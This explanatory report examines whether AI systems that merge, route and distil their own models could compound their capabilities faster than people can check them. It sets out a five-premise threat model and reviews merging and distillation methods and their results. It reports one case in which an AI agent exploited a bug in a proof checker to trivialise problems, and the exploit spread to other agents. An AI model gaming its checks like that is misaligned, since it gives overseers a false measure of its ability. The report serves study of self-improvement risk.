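# AI systems that merge and retrain their own models: how fast they could gain knowledge, and what could go wrong

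## The concern, and the kind of system it assumes

AI developers often train copies of a model separately, for example one on mathematics and another on programming, and then combine them into a single model that keeps most of what each copy learned. At present, people decide which copies to train, how to combine them and whether the result is good enough to use. A concern in AI safety is that a general AI system, one that can handle a wide range of intellectual work, might come to make those decisions about the models inside it. The system would combine the models, retrain the result, test it, keep the best version and start again. If each round made the system more capable, its abilities could grow faster than people could check them.

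The parts of this argument come from research on model merging and self-improving AI, and from work on AI governance. No single publication sets out the whole argument.

### Weights, models and systems

The models discussed here are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions. A language model takes in text and produces a continuation that depends on its weights (also called parameters), the numbers inside the network that training sets. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes the usual sequence of training. In pretraining, the network learns to predict a huge body of human-written text. In fine-tuning, it gets further, narrower training on chosen examples or by trial and reward. The weights stay fixed after that.

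Developers can fine-tune the same pretrained model, called the base model, many times for different purposes. When several of the resulting models work inside one larger AI system, each is called a constituent model.

Fine-tuning a model for one skill can weaken some of its others, which is one reason to want several specialists and a way to combine them. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a base model with 7 billion weights solved 63.4% of the problems in a standard programming test, while a version fine-tuned for programming solved 70.0% and a version fine-tuned for mathematics solved none. The zero probably overstates the damage, since the mathematics model scored 48.8% on a second programming test, compared with 57.3% for the base model.

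An AI system is more than its models. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, write the state of a system at time $t$ as

$$S_t = (B_t, A_t, \theta_t)$$

where $B$ is the hardware and basic software it runs on, $A$ is the lasting material it works with (memory, saved skills, tools, workflows) and $\theta$ is the weights. A change to any of the three can carry over into later use. A system that saves a working recipe to its memory has therefore improved, in a sense, while its model has stayed exactly the same.

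### Four models in one system

A system of this kind might be built on one base model with 70 billion weights. Its developers make four copies and fine-tune each for a different job: mathematics, programming, laboratory procedure and long-term planning. The system also has a memory, a set of tests and computers it can use for training. When a chemist asks it for a series of experiments on battery electrolytes, the planning model lays out the series, the laboratory model writes the procedures, the programming model writes the analysis code and the mathematics model checks the statistics. Routing means sending each task to the model best suited to it.

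Suppose the plans keep failing because the planning model underestimates how long laboratory steps take. The system could merge the planning and laboratory models by computing one new set of weights directly from theirs. Or it could use distillation, training the planning model to reproduce the laboratory model's answers. (Recombination here means merging, routing and distillation together.) The system then retrains the new model briefly on records of past experiments and compares it with the old planning model on the tests. Those tests are the evaluator, because their scores determine which version the system keeps. If the new model scores higher, it replaces the old one, and the next round begins with a slightly different set of four models.

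The process is self-directed if the system, not a person, chooses, tests and adopts the changes. Merging complicates record-keeping because, as Gong and colleagues point out, it gives a model more than one parent. The model's lineage (the record of the models, data and updates it descends from) therefore branches.

Human engineers already run something close to one round of this process. The developer DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it trained separate experts for domains such as mathematics, coding, following instructions and "agent" work, in which a model uses tools over many steps. It then distilled more than ten of these experts into a single model. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same pattern with twelve specialists, each at its peak in its own field but too unbalanced to release alone.

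### The argument in five premises

The worry about such a system running its own rounds rests on five premises:

1. Combining models is cheap, and it works.
2. The combined model can exceed its parts.
3. The system can run the whole process itself.
4. The gains compound quickly from round to round.
5. Human checks miss the growth or lag behind it.

The conclusion is that the system may become more capable faster than people can keep it under control, leaving them responsible for a system whose abilities they last measured several versions ago. The argument needs all of its premises to hold. If a combined model never exceeded its parts, repeated merging would soon stop producing gains. If a person had to approve every round, that person could stop the process. If the gains were slow, even slow checks would keep up.

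Only the first premise describes ordinary practice today. *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) says that developers of the most advanced models often train domain experts and then consolidate them. In *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), one student model recovered 97.0% of the average gain of six specialists. The specialists had all branched from that student and shared its architecture, as is also the case in the four-model example.

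How much computation this takes depends on which steps are counted. Merging weights needs no training, but *Replay, Don't Resample* notes that the merged model often underperforms, and distillation takes substantial computing power. The Solar team's twelve teachers, at 250 billion weights each, would not all fit on its processors at once, so the team swapped them in one at a time. Making the specialists takes even more computation. Genewein and colleagues observe that the training after pretraining has begun to need as much computation as pretraining, or more. A system that kept recombining the same four models would avoid making new specialists, but the models would presumably run out of things to learn from one another.

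There is patchy evidence for the second premise. A combined model can be broader than any of its parts. *Model Merging* (2026) gives the example of a model that can code and a model that can speak Japanese, merged into one that can code in Japanese. Beating a specialist at its own subject is harder. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) presents competition mathematics problems that a fused model solved and that the mathematics specialist got wrong in all four attempts. The paper chose the problems for this reason, so they show that a fused model can beat the specialist but give little indication of how often it does. The student in *Branch and Consolidate* surpassed one of its six specialists and came close to the other five. However, *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026), a study of customer-support models, found that merging several specialists did worse than training one model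 on all the tasks jointly, and that going from three specialists to four did not raise the average score.

Existing systems direct themselves only in part. *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems* (Feng, Panaganti and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest published system to the feared loop. In one set-up, three specialists descended from a single 7-billion-weight model produce joint answers by debate, routing or merging. Each specialist then trains on those answers, and the improved specialists repeat the process, for three rounds by default. Across all set-ups and 15 tasks, individual models improved by 8.0% on average and the joint system by 14.9%. No person needs to step in between rounds, but the researchers fixed the recipe, questions, tests and number of rounds beforehand, so the loop determined only which version had scored best. *Recursa*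 (2026) describes a system with a broader aim, which is to improve its model, its store of knowledge and the software around them. The paper reports gains on tasks held back from the system's learning, and lists extending recursive self-improvement to the model itself as ongoing work.

Fast compounding is conjecture. Three rounds are too few to settle the question, and Genewein and colleagues find no historical precedent to forecast from. They think growth could explode, taper off fairly soon or do anything in between. Fast compounding may also depend less on the absence of people than the premises suggest. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop as a whole research organisation, including both AI and humans. It argues that improvements can feed back strongly into further research with many people still taking part, provided they evaluate and integrate the AI's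 contributions efficiently. On that account, requiring human approval for every new version would be weak protection if approval had become quick.

The premise about human checks has some support from related settings. Genewein and colleagues use the term "Evaluation Problem" for the lack of tests that can scale up as fast as the systems, measure general ability and still work above the human level. They describe a case study in which a group of AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it rewrite a hard problem as a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some other agents raised the alarm but could not stop it. A bug like that makes a system look more able than it is, while hidden growth makes it look less able, but both give the people in charge a wrong measurement. Nobody has yet documented human checks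 falling behind a system that recombines its own models. Gong and colleagues similarly caution that existing safety studies in the wider field reveal ways for systems to fail but do not necessarily demonstrate that risk accumulates as a system improves itself.

### Three neighbouring concerns

*From AGI to ASI*, first posted in June 2026 and revised that November, asks how AI might pass from roughly the level of a median human (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) to a level above that of large groups of experts in virtually every field (artificial superintelligence, or ASI). It lays out four routes:

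- larger training runs, with more computation, bigger models and more data;
- new paradigms, meaning algorithms or architectures that depart sharply from today's;
- collectives of agents that are more intelligent together than any member;
- recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

These routes are not mutually exclusive, and Genewein and colleagues expect that progress on one may boost the others. They do not list recombination as a separate route.

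This concern differs from the familiar worry about ever-larger training runs, which is about what a developer gets by spending more on a model. The four-model system might instead gain by recombining what it already has. Recombination works on today's networks, so it doesn't require a new paradigm.

Recursive self-improvement is a much closer match. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design better machines. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with the stricter definition, in which self-improvement must expand a system's capacity to improve as well as its performance on tasks. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) turns this into a usable test of whether a change the system keeps alters how the next improvement comes about.

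By this test, if the system in the example merges its planning and laboratory models by a fixed recipe and only gets better at planning, it has recombined its models but has not improved recursively. If the merged programming model then writes a better merging procedure, the system has done both. Another system might rewrite the software around its model without changing the weights, which is self-modification without recombination.

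The loop of Feng and colleagues is a borderline case of recursive self-improvement. Its rule never changes, but the improved models produce the training material for the next round. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) classifies the loop as recursive self-improvement, though a stricter definition could exclude it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) observes that people use "self-improvement" for anything from a model revising its own answer to a system conducting AI research, so some looseness is to be expected.

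Collectives also overlap with recombination. Routing work among four specialists resembles a small organisation with a division of labour. Genewein and colleagues note that identical copies of an AI could share what they learn by averaging the updates to their weights, which is very close to merging. But a collective can grow stronger by adding members without changing any member's weights, and it loses that strength when the members stop working together. Merging produces a single model that has the combined skill and that anyone with access can copy.

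### Gaining facts without gaining skill

All five premises concern capability, meaning the range and difficulty of the tasks a system can complete. Knowledge accumulation is broader, covering any lasting increase in what a system can recall or do. The two usually rise together, but not always.

Suppose the laboratory model retrains on thousands of chemical data sheets. Before, it could give the boiling point of one in three solvents in the storeroom. Now it can give the boiling point of every one, and later versions keep the information. The model has accumulated knowledge, but its capability, as measured by any test of experimental design, has not improved.

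Something like this pattern appears in the scores *DeepSeek-V4* reports for two successive base models. The score on a test of short factual questions rose from 28.3 to 55.2, while the score on a well-known set of hard reasoning tasks went from 87.6 to 87.5. The comparison is imperfect because the newer model is a larger network with its own pretraining, so recombination did not produce the difference, and because a score near 88 leaves little room to rise. The newer model did improve a good deal on one programming test, from 62.8 to 76.8.

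The solvent case is hard because a single fact can be all a model lacks to complete a task. Suppose the planning model used to need a boiling point from a chemist before it could schedule a distillation. Once it has the figure, it can finish the schedule alone, even though its planning skill hasn't changed. A planning test in a subject where it already had the facts would not detect the difference.

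## How several models are combined into one

Merging is the simplest of the three kinds of recombination to carry out, because it is arithmetic on weights that already exist.

### Adding up what fine-tuning changed

Most merging methods start from the change that fine-tuning made. If $\theta_0$ is the full list of weights in the base model and $\theta_i$ is the list after fine-tuning for job $i$, the task vector is the difference between them:

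$$\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0$$

The merged model is the base model plus some amount of each task vector:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 + \sum_i \alpha_i \tau_i$$

The coefficient $\alpha_i$ sets how much of each model's change is added. Researchers call this method task arithmetic. With two models and both coefficients set to 0.5, it gives the plain average of their weights.

Suppose the base model has only two weights, 2.0 and 1.0. Fine-tuning changes them to 3.0 and 0.4 in the planning model, and to 2.2 and 1.8 in the laboratory model. The task vectors are therefore (1.0, -0.6) and (0.2, 0.8). With coefficients of 0.5, the changes average to (0.6, 0.1), so the merged model has weights of 2.6 and 1.1. A real merge repeats this calculation for each of the 70 billion weights, without using any training data.

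Subtracting task vectors can work too. *Model Merging*, a doctoral thesis by Donato Crisostomi, gives the example of a model fine-tuned on toxic text. Subtracting its task vector from the base model makes the base model less toxic.

The thesis uses the way training works to explain why adding lists of numbers can add skills. Training changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that most quickly reduces the model's errors on the examples. If fine-tuning were a single step computed over all the examples for a job, the task vector would be that step. Adding the task vectors for several jobs would then amount to taking one training step on all the jobs at once.

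Real fine-tuning takes many steps, so the match is approximate, and it gets worse the longer the specialist trains. The thesis reports that merging specialists after one pass through their data can work as well as merging fully trained ones, or better. A system that used more computation to train its specialists could therefore improve them but end up with a worse merged model.

### Why a common ancestor matters

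Averaging the weights of two networks that have the same architecture but started from different random weights usually produces a useless network, even if both learned the same task equally well. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, attribute this to the order of the units inside the networks and to the distance between the two sets of weights.

The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary, so a layer of $n$ units has $n!$ possible orders that all compute the same thing (3,628,800 for ten units). If one network has a layer whose first unit responds to numbers and whose second responds to dates, a separately trained network might have learned the same two units in the opposite order. Averaging the two layers position by position would blend a number unit with a date unit in both positions, and the merged layer would do neither job properly. Copies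 of one base model avoid this problem because fine-tuning mostly leaves each unit in the role that pretraining gave it.

Distance matters because of what may lie between the two models. Developers measure a model's errors with a number called the loss, and training searches for weights that make it low. One can picture the loss as the height of a landscape. Two independently trained networks often sit in different valleys, with a ridge at the midpoint, whereas copies fine-tuned from one base model tend to stay in the same valley. Song and Zheng give a limit on the damage that averaging can do:

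$$\mathcal{L}\left(\frac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\right) - \frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)}{2} \le \frac{\beta}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2$$

The left side is the loss of the averaged model minus the average loss of its two parents. On the right, $\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert$ is the distance between the parents and $\beta$ is an upper limit on how sharply the loss curves. Doubling the distance quadruples the worst-case increase in loss. Distant models may still merge well, but the guarantee soon becomes too weak to be useful as the distance grows.

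Some methods can merge networks that have no common ancestor. One method in Crisostomi's thesis reorders the units of several networks until they match, then averages the weights. When merging five networks, it improved accuracy by as much as 20% over earlier methods. So far this has worked mainly on small networks. The thesis describes merging large models that differ in architecture, or in how they split text into pieces, as largely unsolved. A system would probably need a different method to merge in a model from outside its own family.

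### When the changes conflict

Specialists with a common ancestor can still change the same weight in opposite directions. In the two-weight example, training on planning lowered the second weight by 0.6, and training on laboratory work raised it by 0.8. The average is a rise of 0.1, so the two changes almost cancel. This effect, called interference, leaves the merged model with very little of either change.

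TIES-Merging, a method from 2023, is designed to prevent the cancelling. It first trims each task vector by setting the smallest changes to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes to find the dominant sign, and averages only the changes with that sign. If all four changes in the example survive the trimming, those to the first weight still average to 0.6, because both are positive. For the second weight, the rise of 0.8 outweighs the fall of 0.6, so the method keeps 0.8 and discards the other change. The result is (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0.6, 0.1).

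The merged model now keeps all of the laboratory model's change to the second weight and none of the planning model's. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much planning relied on that weight, which the method doesn't measure.

The choice of recipe can matter a great deal. In *MOPD*, a study from Peking University and the Chinese company Xiaomi, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained three specialists from one 30-billion-weight model, in mathematics, software engineering and following instructions. They scored each combined model on a scale where 0 is the level of the starting model and 1 is the level of the specialists. Plain averaging scored 0.33, while task arithmetic scored 0.86. One likely reason is that averaging three models multiplies every change by one third, which may shrink it too much to preserve the skill. Task arithmetic recovered all of the specialist's gain in following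 instructions but only 73% of the gain in mathematics.

Crisostomi's thesis goes further than TIES by treating the change to each layer as a table of numbers, and finds that a few patterns account for most of the change. Separating overlapping patterns before adding them up improved on earlier merging methods by about 15 percentage points on average. The tests used image classifiers, the largest of which had about 300 million weights, less than 1/200 the size of each model in the four-model example. It is not yet known whether large language models behave the same way.

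There is still no standard, low-compute way to predict whether a given merge will work. Success depends on the models themselves, which ones are combined, and the merging method. People have mostly found good recipes by trial and error, which a computer can also do.

### Searching for a recipe

Evolutionary search automates the trial and error of finding a good merging recipe. A program proposes some recipes, builds the merged models and scores each on a test. It then varies the best recipes to get new ones and repeats the process. Building a merged model takes little compute. Most of the compute goes to scoring, because every model has to answer the test questions.

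Akiba and colleagues at the Japanese company Sakana AI published an early version in 2024. Their program divided the models into fixed groups of weights, such as layers, and searched for the best coefficients for each group. One search tried 1,000 merged models to produce a model that could do mathematics in Japanese.

Sakana's later method, M2N2, does away with the fixed groups. As Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025), in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, describe it, the program keeps an archive of models and repeats these steps:

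1. Pick two models from the archive.
2. Choose a random point at which to split their lists of weights, and a mixing ratio.
3. Mix the weights before the split in that ratio, say 70 to 30, and the weights after it in the reverse ratio, 30 to 70.
4. Score the new model, and add it to the archive if it beats the worst model there.

New models can become parents in their turn, so the splits accumulate and the recipes get more intricate over time.

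The program also keeps the archive varied by limiting the credit for each test question and splitting it among the models that solve it. A model that solves questions few others can solve therefore scores well even if its average is mediocre. When picking a second parent, the program is more likely to choose a model that does well where the first parent does badly.

In the main language experiment, Abrantes and colleagues merged a model specialized in mathematics with one specialized in web shopping, each with 7 billion weights. M2N2 and the comparison methods each had 1,000 evaluations to find a good merge.

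| Model | Mathematics | Web shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics specialist | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| Web-shopping specialist | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| Search with one coefficient per layer | 47.2 | 50.9 | 49.1 |
| M2N2 | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |

M2N2 found the best compromise, with a merged model that kept nearly all of the shopping skill but only a little over half of the mathematics. Most of M2N2's advantage over simpler searches came from parts of the method other than the pairing rule. Without that rule, the average was 63.0, which differed from the full method's average by less than the variation between runs. Removing the movable split points lowered the average to 61.2.

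The same method worked on image generators. Abrantes and colleagues merged four of them, scoring the candidates only on Japanese captions, and the merged model still handled English prompts well. However, nothing in the procedure ensures that untested skills will survive.

Both of Sakana's methods spend most of their computation on scoring. MERGE³, a method in Crisostomi's thesis, reduces this cost by asking each candidate only a small sample of the test questions and estimating how it would do on the rest. The estimate uses item response theory, a statistical method from exam design, which gives the probability that a model answers question $i$ correctly as

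$$P_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i\cdot\gamma+b_i}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is a list of the model's abilities, $a_i$ describes which abilities question $i$ requires, and $b_i$ is the question's difficulty. MERGE³ measures the parents' abilities once, on the full test. It assumes that a merged model's abilities are a weighted combination of its parents'. A few answers from the merged model are enough to estimate the weights, and the formula then predicts its performance on the remaining questions.

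The thesis estimates that Sakana's original search would take 62 days on a single consumer graphics card. MERGE³ took 21 hours, testing each candidate on 100 questions. The resulting model answered 42% of questions correctly on a Japanese mathematics test, compared with 49% for the model from Sakana's search. Part of the time saved came from trying 175 candidates instead of 1,000, so the lower score may not be due only to the shorter test.

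Comparing MERGE³ runs with each other is more informative because they all tried the same number of candidates. Cutting the sample from 100 questions to 20 roughly halved the time again, to a little over 10 hours, but accuracy fell to 34%. A system recombining its own models would face the same tradeoff, because testing on fewer questions would let it run more rounds but would also make it keep the wrong version more often.

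The assumption that a merged model's abilities are a weighted combination of its parents' abilities could also fail. If two task vectors interfere badly, the merged model may lose an ability that both parents had, and no sensible weighting would describe the result. The thesis defends the assumption on the grounds that the search is only for merges that turn out well, and its estimates were more accurate than those of general-purpose methods on five standard tests.

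### Routing between specialists

Routing avoids interference by keeping the specialists' weights separate. In the simplest version, a small program called a router reads each request and passes it to one model. Routing takes more storage than merging. Four models with 70 billion weights each take up 280 billion weights, even though each request uses only 70 billion of them. Merging the four would leave a single model of 70 billion.

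Routing can also happen inside a network. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many alternative blocks, and a router picks a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). The larger version of *DeepSeek-V4* has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them for each token. The word "expert" is misleading because the blocks normally train together from the start, and a block need not correspond to any subject a person would recognise.

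Developers can instead build a mixture from separately trained specialists. They place the corresponding blocks from each specialist side by side in each layer, average the remaining weights and train a router to choose between the blocks. The four-model system could then use the laboratory block for the name of a solvent and the mathematics block for the number that follows it. Because this design averages the weights outside the blocks, the specialists still need a common ancestor.

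Training the router usually requires examples of each kind of task. MASS, a method described in Crisostomi's thesis, doesn't need them. It stores the main patterns of change for each specialist alongside the merged network. When an input arrives, MASS compares the network's internal response partway through with these patterns, then applies only the changes from the specialists whose patterns fit best. For image classification, this recovered up to 98% of the specialists' accuracy and needed about twice the storage of one model.

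A trained router still did somewhat better, reaching 98.3% of the specialists' accuracy on a set of 20 tasks, compared with 96.6% for the version of MASS that needs no examples. A self-directed system would have plenty of labelled examples from its own past work, so it might have little reason to avoid training a router.

Storage may be less of an obstacle than the count of 280 billion suggests. The method in the thesis keeps only the strongest patterns in each task vector. This fits 20 image specialists into the space of two full models and retains over 99% of their accuracy. If the method also worked for language models, a system could keep a large library of old specialists and bring one back when needed.

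### Distillation from several teachers

In the older form of distillation, a teacher model writes out answers and a student model trains only on those answers. When the student later makes a mistake of its own, it is in a situation that its training never covered.

On-policy distillation gets round this by having the student write the answers and the teacher assess them. Ma and colleagues set out the version with several teachers:

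1. Fine-tune the base model on a broad range of tasks to get a starting model.
2. Train one copy of the starting model for each subject, by trial and reward. These copies become the teachers, and their weights no longer change.
3. Give a problem to the student, which is another copy of the starting model, and have it write an answer.
4. Pass the answer to the teacher for that subject, which computes how likely it would have been to write each token.
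5. Adjust the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and go back to step 3 with new problems.

The adjustment for each token depends on the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$A_t = \log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)}{p_{\text{student}}(y_t)}$$

Suppose the student wrote a token to which it had given a probability of 0.4. If the teacher gives that token a probability of 0.1, $A_t$ is about -1.39 and training makes the student less likely to write it again. If the teacher gives it 0.8, $A_t$ is about 0.69 and the token becomes more likely.

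The student thus gets feedback on every token, whereas training by trial and reward often gives a single score for a whole answer. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, it came close to the teachers' level after about 25,000 practice problems in following instructions and 30,000 in software engineering. Training one model on all the subjects together, by trial and reward, needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each subject to get to a similar level. (These figures leave out the problems that the teachers themselves had trained on.)

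This procedure involves routing, because each answer goes to only one teacher. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a model for engineering work that learned from four teachers this way. To save effort, its developers compared the student with the teacher only on the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each point, and grouped all other tokens together.

Ma and colleagues compared on-policy distillation with the alternatives, using the same scale from 0 for the starting model to 1 for the specialists:

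| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain average of the specialists' weights | 0.33 |
| Training one model on the subjects one after another | 0.78 |
| Training the student on answers written by the teachers | 0.82 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.86 |
| Training one model on all the subjects together | 0.88 |
| On-policy distillation from the specialists | 0.94 |

This is good evidence that distillation can keep more of the specialists' skill than simple merging, but weaker evidence that it beats merging in general, because the team was testing its own method and did not compare it with TIES-Merging or an evolutionary search. The scores also do not account for the extra training that distillation needs. Task arithmetic reached 0.86 without any training beyond that of the specialists.

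Distillation only partly removes the need for a common ancestor, even though the student never takes over the teachers' weights. Ma and colleagues found that training was stable when the teachers had the same origin as the student, and they consider this shared origin critical. The token-by-token comparison also requires teacher and student to divide text in the same way. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) describes five specialists in tasks that combine images and text, all trained from one base model. Their shared architecture and vocabulary made both merging and this kind of distillation possible.

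A student model can still learn from a model outside its family by training on that model's written answers, as in the older form of distillation. A self-recombining system can use this method to bring in outside knowledge, though probably less efficiently.

### What developers of leading models do

Developers that publish their methods seem to prefer distillation for combining specialist models. DeepSeek used it in V4 to replace a stage that trained one model on a mixture of subjects by trial and reward. *DeepSeek-V4* says that distillation largely avoids the performance loss that often comes with merging weights. The company also built software that keeps the teacher models in shared storage and loads each one only when needed, which allows a practically unlimited number of them. DeepSeek estimated that V4 was roughly three to six months behind the most advanced models in reasoning.

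Xiaomi made the same choice for a model with 309 billion weights. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) states that the company distilled several teachers into one model instead of merging their weights. The teachers covered areas such as mathematics, coding, web search and safety. On ten of 12 tests, the final model beat the best teacher or came within a point of it. On the other two, it scored 45.4 against the best teacher's 51.7 in web search, and 86.2 against 90.1 in creative writing. The best "teacher" for creative writing was the student itself before distillation, so the process weakened a skill it already had.

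Xiaomi kept the approach for a later model, MiMo-V2.5, which handles images as well as text. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), that model's teachers included a frozen copy of the student. On prompts where the other teachers would have pushed the student toward unfamiliar behaviour, the copy kept it closer to its earlier behaviour. This looks like a sensible precaution against losses like those seen in creative writing.

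Other developers also do this. Solar Open 2 combines twelve specialists, and *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) places Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 in the same broad group. None of this shows how developers that keep their training methods private build their models.

Weight merging has two main uses. According to Crisostomi's thesis, companies often fine-tune a model several times for the same task with different settings, then average the weights to get a better version. Merging models with different skills is more common among people who share models openly. At the time of writing, roughly 30% of the models on a well-known public leaderboard were merges.

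One limitation discussed in the thesis is that merging one specialist per task suits a family of related checkpoints (saved versions of a model) better than it suits a single frontier model. The strongest models are increasingly generalists whose abilities come from training on many kinds of data, so there may be no neat set of specialists to merge. Merging should still be useful, according to the thesis, for maintaining families of models and carrying skills over from one release to the next.

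The four-model system in the example is a family of this kind, so the warning does not rule it out. All four models start from one base and should merge fairly well at first, but they might not stay close. Abrantes and colleagues note that merging becomes impractical once models have moved too far from their base. They suggest that models that evolve together would tend to remain compatible, because a model that could no longer merge with the others would leave no descendants, but have not tested this.

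Xiaomi's report describes a cycle that could avoid the problem. After distillation, the student can go through specialised training again to produce a new set of teachers for the next student. Each generation of specialists would then share a recent ancestor, even if the models had changed a great deal since the original base model.

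## Whether a combined model knows more than its parts

A family of models could stay compatible through many generations of merging, but this would matter little if each merged model could do only what its parents already did. The argument's second premise is that a combined model can exceed its parts, which could mean any of three things:

- Coverage: one model can do whatever any of its parents could do.
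- Integration: the model can solve problems that need two parents' skills together.
- Novelty: the model gains something that no parent's knowledge implies.

Suppose the four-model system merges its planning and laboratory models. To show coverage, the merged model would have to match the planning model on planning tests and the laboratory model on laboratory tests.

A test of integration needs problems that neither parent model can solve alone. For example, the task might be to fit twelve battery experiments into a week when their order depends on how long each cell takes to dry. The planning model can build a timetable but gets the drying times wrong, while the laboratory model knows the drying times but can't build a timetable. If the merged model succeeds, it has integrated the two skills. A stricter test would also let the parents work together by exchanging messages. If they could solve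 the problem that way, merging would have given one model a new skill, but the system as a whole could already do the task.

It is hardest to show that a merged model has gained new knowledge. The model might correctly predict an electrolyte's conductivity, which nobody had measured and which the parent models had not learned enough to predict. To rule out luck, testers would have to give the parents as many attempts as the merged model. They would also have to make sure the answer hadn't appeared in any later training data.

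### How much survives a merge

Merged models often fall short even of coverage. When M2N2 merged a mathematics model with a web-shopping model, the result kept only a little over half of the mathematics. *ReasonAny* (2026) reports that when models trained for long step-by-step reasoning were merged with models specialised in particular fields, existing methods typically damaged both the reasoning and the specialist skill. The paper's tests suggest that reasoning depends on weights with small gradients, which have little immediate effect on the model's errors. A merging method that keeps only the most prominent changes might therefore discard changes that reasoning needs.

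Merging can cause losses that tests of the trained skills would miss. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, studied abilities that fine-tuning produces without aiming at them. The merged model kept most of such an ability when both parents had it, but when only one did, merging usually weakened it faster than the skill that parent was trained for.

Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) set a demanding standard for coverage in *EvoGM*. They fine-tuned ten specialists from one model with 1.5 billion weights, then searched for a single merge that would do well on eight tests for which no specialist had trained. The merged model averaged 0.355 on the test questions, above the base model's 0.327 but below the best specialist's 0.373. The comparison seems to pick the best specialist separately for each test, so 0.373 is roughly what a perfect router would achieve. When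 the search could make a different merged model for each test, the average rose to 0.419, but a system would then have to store eight models or their recipes.

### Problems that need two skills

Integration has some direct support, mostly from work on adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of an unchanged base model. *Tensorized Clustered LoRA Merging for Multi-Task Interference* (2025) tested integration on school mathematics problems with huge numbers. One problem involves a robe that takes 2,287,720 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white. A model has to interpret each problem and then write a program to do the arithmetic.

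| Model | Correct answers | Invalid programs |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics adapter | 11.8% | 562 |
| Programming adapter | 8.0% | 159 |
| TIES merge | 10.6% | 223 |
| Best merge | 15.7% | 201 |

The best merge solved about a third more problems than the mathematics adapter. A likely reason is that the mathematics adapter often interpreted the problem correctly but wrote a program that would not run. This gain is a modest form of integration, and it depended on the merging method. The TIES merge did worse than the mathematics adapter alone.

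*LoRA Soups* (Prabhakar, 2024) reports a larger effect on mathematics problems of this sort. A method that learns how much of each adapter to use beat other ways of merging by 43% on average, and beat a single adapter trained on both datasets by 12%. The second comparison is more informative because pooling the data is the obvious alternative to merging.

*Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs* (2025) describes a problem that required finding two figures in a financial document and doing a calculation with them. The finance model misread one figure, and the mathematics model went off topic. The merged model found both figures and calculated correctly. The paper selected this case as an illustration and also included a failure, so the example shows how a merged model can combine its parts' abilities, but not how often this happens.

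Merging does not always match joint training, however. Zhou and Rodolà merged pairs of "activation oracles", models trained to answer questions about what is happening inside another model. Each parent had trained on one task. An oracle trained on both tasks together developed an ability to audit other models that no weighted merge of the parents matched.

*Position* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that a combined model knows more than its parts. Suppose one adapter has learned that Anna is married to Ben, and another that Ben lives in Oslo. The theory suggests that combining the two would not enable the model to say where Anna's husband lives. A merged model that wrote out its reasoning might still name Ben first and then recall his city, since this needs only for it to have kept both facts. This may partly explain why mathematics and programming combine relatively well, since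 the model can write out its understanding of the problem before it writes any code.

### Questions that every parent failed

The most striking claim that merging produces something new comes from *Model Merging to Evolution* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Its method, MERGEvolve, merged ten specialists fine-tuned from one model with 2 billion weights, giving more influence to those that did better on 200 practice questions. It then made ten copies of the merged model with small random changes to the weights, scored them, and shifted the model's weights toward those of the better copies. It repeated this step ten times.

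To look for new abilities, the team collected the test questions that all ten parents had failed and counted how many the final model answered correctly. The paper does not say how many questions all ten failed, but that number cannot be higher than the number the best parent failed on the same 1,000-question test. The last column below gives the resulting upper limit on the number of new correct answers.

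| Test | Form of answer | Best parent's score | Share of all-failed questions answered | New correct answers, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C (school science) | Usually four options | 57.3% | 13.95% | 60 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | Four options | 52.9% | 9.46% | 45 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions) | Up to ten options | 26.6% | 7.81% | 57 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | Free answer | 30.4% | 6.32% | 44 |
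| MATH (competition problems) | Free answer | 14.3% | 2.26% | 19 |

The scores of 13.95% and 9.46% on the four-option tests are well below the 25% expected from random guessing, but they don't prove that the model learned nothing. If ten related models all fail a question, they may all have chosen the same plausible wrong answer, and a model merged from them will often choose it too. It would then score below chance even if it had improved.

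A better comparison would give the parents another try at the questions they all failed. If each of ten parents has a one-in-ten chance of answering a question correctly, all ten will fail it about 35% of the time, and an eleventh attempt by any of them would still succeed one time in ten. Any set of questions that every parent failed will include some of these unlucky failures, so a repeat attempt could seem to show a new ability when nothing had changed.

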